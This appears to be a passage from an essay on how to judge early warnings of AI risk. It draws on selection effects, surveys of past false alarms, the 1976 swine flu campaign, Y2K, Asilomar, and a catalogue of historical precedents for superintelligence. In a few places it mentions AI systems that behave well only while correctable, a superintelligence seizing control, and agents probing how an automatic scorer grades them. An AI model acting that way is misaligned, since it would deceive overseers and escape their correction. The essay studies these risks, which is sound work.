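Anyone who waits for a warning also has to decide which warnings to believe. Szilard's story appeals to advocates of early action because the people who doubted him turned out to be wrong. But if uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, hardly anyone would know about his secret patent or cite it in a debate about AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when people remember or choose examples because of how they turned out. Critics of AI alarm can make the same mistake in reverse, as CSIS did when it compared AI to past panics it had picked because they came to nothing.

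A made-up case shows how much the choice of examples matters. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, and that specialists give early warning of 40 of those 50. How strongly a warning indicates a real danger then depends on how often specialists also warn of dangers that are not real.

| | Few false warnings | Many false warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers that prompt a warning | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
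| Unreal dangers that prompt a warning | 20 of 950 | 360 of 950 |
| Chance that a given warning is right | 40/60 = 67% | 40/400 = 10% |

Both worlds contain 40 people like Szilard, but a warning raises the chance that a danger is real from 5 per cent to 67 per cent in the first world and only to 10 per cent in the second.

Now suppose a listener thinks the two worlds equally likely and hears about one vindicated warning. If the speaker drew that warning at random from a complete list, the listener has learned something, because a random warning is much more likely to be right in the first world. The listener's confidence in the first world should rise from 50 per cent to

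0.67 / (0.67 + 0.10) ≈ 0.87.

If the speaker went looking for a warning that had proved correct, they would have found one in either world, so the listener's confidence should stay at 50 per cent. People who cite Szilard chose him by looking for such a warning.

Warnings can still be worth acting on even if their record is poor. Suppose that responding to a warning costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 if the danger is real. In the second world, responding to all 400 warnings costs 400 and prevents losses of 800. If each response cost 3, the total cost would be 1,200, and it would be better to ignore them all. So deciding whether to respond requires knowing the cost of each kind of response as well as how often warnings fail.

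### Looking for another Szilard

AI Impacts has looked for other people who acted early on a new danger. According to its page *Examples of early action on risks*, if few people have ever tried to prevent an unfamiliar danger many years ahead, a shortage of successes means little, but if many have tried and failed, that may justify pessimism about work on AI safety. The page's four examples all concern nuclear weapons, and three concern Szilard: his patent, his campaign for secrecy, and his letter with Einstein. The fourth is the novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons.

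For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 further leads, which came from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty for good suggestions. He scored the cases from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: how many years ahead people acted, how new the threat was, how severe it was, how little other scientists shared the concern, how complex a prediction the solution required, how specific the solution was to that threat, and how little feedback people got while working on it. The number of years ahead and the lack of feedback counted most towards the total.

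Szilard, whom Korzekwa included for comparison, scored 7.24. Antibiotic resistance scored highest of the new cases, at 7.11, and the average was 5.6. Korzekwa found no clear example of a prescient action, though he thought six cases deserved more research. He warned that the scores were very uncertain. His high estimates were on average 80 per cent above his low ones, and more than half of the cases had high estimates above Szilard's score.

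The scores measure how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, so a mistaken warning can score highly. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that predicted famines on a scale that never occurred, scored 5.99, higher than the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which scored 5.70. The survey therefore cannot supply the missing rate of true and false warnings, even if every score is right.

Its best new case is also weaker than it looks. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Alexander Fleming warned that people who took too little penicillin might make microbes resistant to it. Researchers had already reported resistant staphylococci in 1942, and such bacteria were common in some hospitals by the end of the decade. AI Impacts says that Fleming's warning came more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance, but that interval fits pneumococci, a different kind of bacteria. Fleming also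 said in the lecture that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory, so he was describing something that scientists had already seen.

Korzekwa's most interesting finding is that people nearly always had some way to learn whether their preparations were working. The cases averaged only 3.8 on the feedback criterion, where a lower score means more feedback, and none scored above 7. Those who prepared New Orleans for a hurricane like Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against invasion, could learn from other countries' wars. He suggests that feedback may be so common that AI researchers should expect it too, or that AI may be a rare exception because people get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence.

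Events since 2020 fit the first interpretation for ordinary failures. OpenAI learned from the break-in at Hugging Face which of its safeguards did not work. The second interpretation could still be true of a permanent loss of control, since a system that behaves well while people can correct it may behave differently once they cannot. The 20 cases are little help in choosing between the two, because human enemies were the only danger in them that could understand and evade the precautions against it.

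### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A larger study, Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013), examined 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a minor or imaginary risk. It counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was absent. Four cases qualified: the 1976 swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

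Their list classes about a third of the 88 cases as real risks, including acid rain and second-hand smoke, and roughly another third as undecided. In 11 cases people had raised an alarm but no regulator had acted. The remaining 13 involved either another hazard that the critics had overlooked or a choice between two risks. Nitrites in bacon, for example, prevent botulism but can form substances that cause cancer.

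Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions. They argue persuasively that the critics who collected these cases to prove that regulators overreact were usually wrong or premature. But the figures do not show that false alarms are rare. Among the cases the list classifies as either real risks or false alarms, about one in eight was a false alarm. If all the undecided cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to more than half.

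*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected to how risks were classified in an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that the earlier version labelled risks "real" based on deliberately cautious safety assumptions or statistical associations that might not be causal. Such standards can make a non-existent risk count as real, which might explain why it found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

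The definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case does not count as a regulatory false alarm. An estimate of how often warnings are right has to include this case.

Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are scarce partly because regulators demand so much evidence before they act. If so, we cannot infer from the small number how many there would be under a more precautionary policy. Similarly, a court that convicts only on overwhelming evidence will convict few innocent people, but it might convict more if it lowered its standard. Advocates of action on AI usually want governments to act on less evidence than regulators required for food additives and pesticides.

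Products and pollutants are a poor comparison class for superintelligence in other ways too. Scientists could feed saccharin to rats and eventually learn that it caused their bladder cancer by a mechanism that seems irrelevant to people. Mistakes also did fairly little harm when there was an alternative, such as another sweetener or cleaner food factories. If governments banned superintelligence, nobody would find out whether it would have been dangerous. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, such a ban could hardly ever count as a false alarm, even if it was unnecessary, because the evidence to prove that would not exist.

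Other reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases, have their own faults. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects several as starting points for estimating the risk from AI, while acknowledging that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. A class of all new technologies would make catastrophe look very unlikely, but most technologies could not plausibly have ended civilisation. A class of past predictions of human extinction could not include a correct one, because nobody would be left to record it.

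### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In one of the four false alarms, the swine flu scare of 1976, officials acted early, relying on expert advice and a historical comparison. In January of that year, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta identified the virus in his case and three others as swine flu, which seldom infected people who had not been near pigs. Investigators eventually confirmed 13 cases. Estimates of how many recruits were infected, including those who did not fall ill, range from about 200 to 500.

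Scientists believed that a virus similar to the one at Fort Dix had caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about half a million Americans. Few people under 50 had antibodies to it. Some specialists thought that pandemics came every 11 years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and others that old strains returned after 60 or 70 years. The Fort Dix outbreak roughly fit both theories, which rested on a handful of epidemics.

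Officials expressed more certainty about the danger as the warning passed up through the government. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), a study commissioned by a later health secretary, found that most of the CDC's outside advisers had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent, but none of them gave a figure at their meeting on 10 March. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility". Two days after that, the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

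On 24 March President Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four had minor symptoms and two had none, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The campaign still began on 1 October, after a delay in which manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to protect them from lawsuits.

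Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people in ten weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. Meanwhile, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disorder affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December. No swine flu epidemic appeared anywhere that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

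The comparison with 1918 fails the test that Hesse and Bartha set for analogies. The two viruses had similar surface proteins, which made it likely that young people would lack immunity. But nobody had shown that those proteins made the 1918 virus so deadly, and a mild virus of the same type had circulated in the 1920s. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that a member of the health secretary's staff brought it up. But Sencer's own memorandum, which Neustadt and Fineberg reproduce, mentions the 1918 pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths in the second item on its list of facts.

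Officials could have justified buying the vaccine without mentioning 1918. The much milder pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, a $135 million programme would pay for itself at any probability above

135 / (0.5 × 3,900) ≈ 7 per cent.

For a pandemic like that of 1957, which cost $7 billion, the threshold would be about 4 per cent. Both figures lie within the advisers' private range, and neither includes the value of the lives saved. In that respect Ford was unlucky, and Hansen and Tickner likewise think that the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

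Vaccinating 40 million people before the virus had reappeared is much harder to defend. At the March meeting Russell Alexander, a public-health specialist from Seattle, asked what evidence would lead officials to store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storing it, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country in that time. That was a serious argument in March, but by October the southern hemisphere's flu season had passed without a swine flu epidemic, and officials had no agreed way to take this into account. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise them for deciding more than they had to and for making no provision to reconsider.

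Sencer and Millar reply that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. This argument supports buying vaccine that may go to waste, but it is a weaker defence of injecting people, because the injections also put lives at risk. For AI, "if-then" commitments would settle the equivalent of Alexander's question in advance.

### Y2K, Asilomar and the famine that never came

By 1977, swine flu was clearly a false alarm, because most Americans had not been vaccinated and still did not catch it. Other cases are harder to classify, because the disaster fails to occur whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

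The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the best-known example. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, at a worldwide cost usually estimated at hundreds of billions of dollars, while newspapers speculated about failing power grids and falling aircraft. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people still cite this as proof that technological panics are foolish, and others as proof that preparation works.

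Both sides would expect a quiet New Year, so it cannot settle the matter, but other evidence can help. The fault was real. When programmers set computers' clocks forward, many programs failed, and some that nobody had corrected later failed in use. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. This suggests that the predictions of general collapse were exaggerated and that organisations could have let some less important systems fail and repaired them afterwards.

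AI Impacts gave Y2K a middling score partly because people could solve the problem fairly easily, even if they started late. Programmers also knew the exact date of the danger and could test a repair in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. AI developers can test a model before release too, but no test shows how it would behave if it really could take control.

The Asilomar conference is a different kind of hard case. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions,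 which would be stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The American government turned the recommendations into rules in 1976 and started to relax them within three years.

No epidemic followed from the recombinant DNA experiments that scientists agreed to restrict at Asilomar. After the rules loosened, laboratories carried out vastly more of these experiments with much less containment, and the feared diseases still did not appear. The original danger was therefore probably very small, which makes Asilomar a false alarm in retrospect. People usually call it a success because scientists agreed on restraint, but their agreement is not evidence that the restraint prevented anything.

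It was still a sensible response to what biologists knew in 1975. The pause was short, the precautions varied with the risk, and experience gave regulators a reason to relax them. American patients could buy insulin from genetically altered bacteria by 1983, so any delay to medicine was modest. A short pause and adjustable precautions are easier to copy for AI than the agreement itself, because biologists depended on a few public funders who could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies are competing for an enormous market.

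*The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and food production grew faster than the population. His defenders cannot easily argue that the warning averted the disaster, because he had written that no emergency programme could prevent it. New varieties of wheat and rice did much to prevent it, and plant breeders had begun introducing them before the book appeared.

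Fear of overpopulation, which many officials shared with Ehrlich, also helped to justify severe policies. India sterilised millions of people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure, and China began to limit most couples to one child in 1980. When the forecasts failed, nobody could reverse these measures for the people affected. Asilomar and *The Population Bomb* were both false alarms, but Asilomar only inconvenienced some biologists for a few years. The comparison gives advocates of action on AI a reason to prefer measures that they could withdraw without lasting harm if their warnings proved wrong.

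### A catalogue of precedents for superintelligence

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, by the economist James Miller (2026), describes 13 ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical examples of each, rather than relying on one or two famous cases. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire with a small force by exploiting its divisions and allying with its subjects. The Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect Roman emperors, murdered some of them and once auctioned the throne. Soviet factories are said to have met quotas set by weight by making a few huge, useless nails. Miller argues that fears about AI are not fantasies, because they follow patterns people have seen before.

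Miller's catalogue is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because he selected every example for having "already caused serious harm". In the terms of the earlier example, he has collected many of the 40 vindicated warnings and none of the 20 or 360 mistaken ones. Adding more cases chosen this way would not make the evidence stronger. The Wagner Group, one of his examples, rebelled and marched on Moscow in 2023, but most private military companies in the world have never attacked their employers, and the same was true in 2019.

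Counterexamples are easy to find. The Swiss Guard has served the popes since 1506, and most of its members died defending Clement VII when a mutinous army sacked Rome in 1527. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, seven years after Cortés's victory, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico alive. A useful study would count all such guards and expeditions and examine what distinguished the ones that seized power. In a comment under *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that examples of successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

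Some of his examples also had less permanent results than the disaster he fears. The Janissaries, an elite Ottoman corps, killed sultans and blocked reforms, but Sultan Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826. The Wagner revolt ended within about a day. These cases support the claim that a powerful servant may turn on its master, but they give much less support to the claim that nobody could ever regain control. A superintelligence might be harder to defeat than any human army, but showing this requires an argument about superintelligence.

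*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post on the forecasting and AI blog Bounded Regret, warns that stories convey risks well but predict them poorly, because most are too specific to be probable. Miller's catalogue is most useful if readers treat it as a set of such stories. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible, and anyone who thinks an obedient system could never exploit a badly chosen target has to account for the example of the nails. Researchers can then look for the same mechanism in AI systems, as they did when they found OpenAI's agents trying to work out how an automatic scorer graded them. That observation is better evidence about AI than the nails are, because nobody picked it out of several centuries of history.
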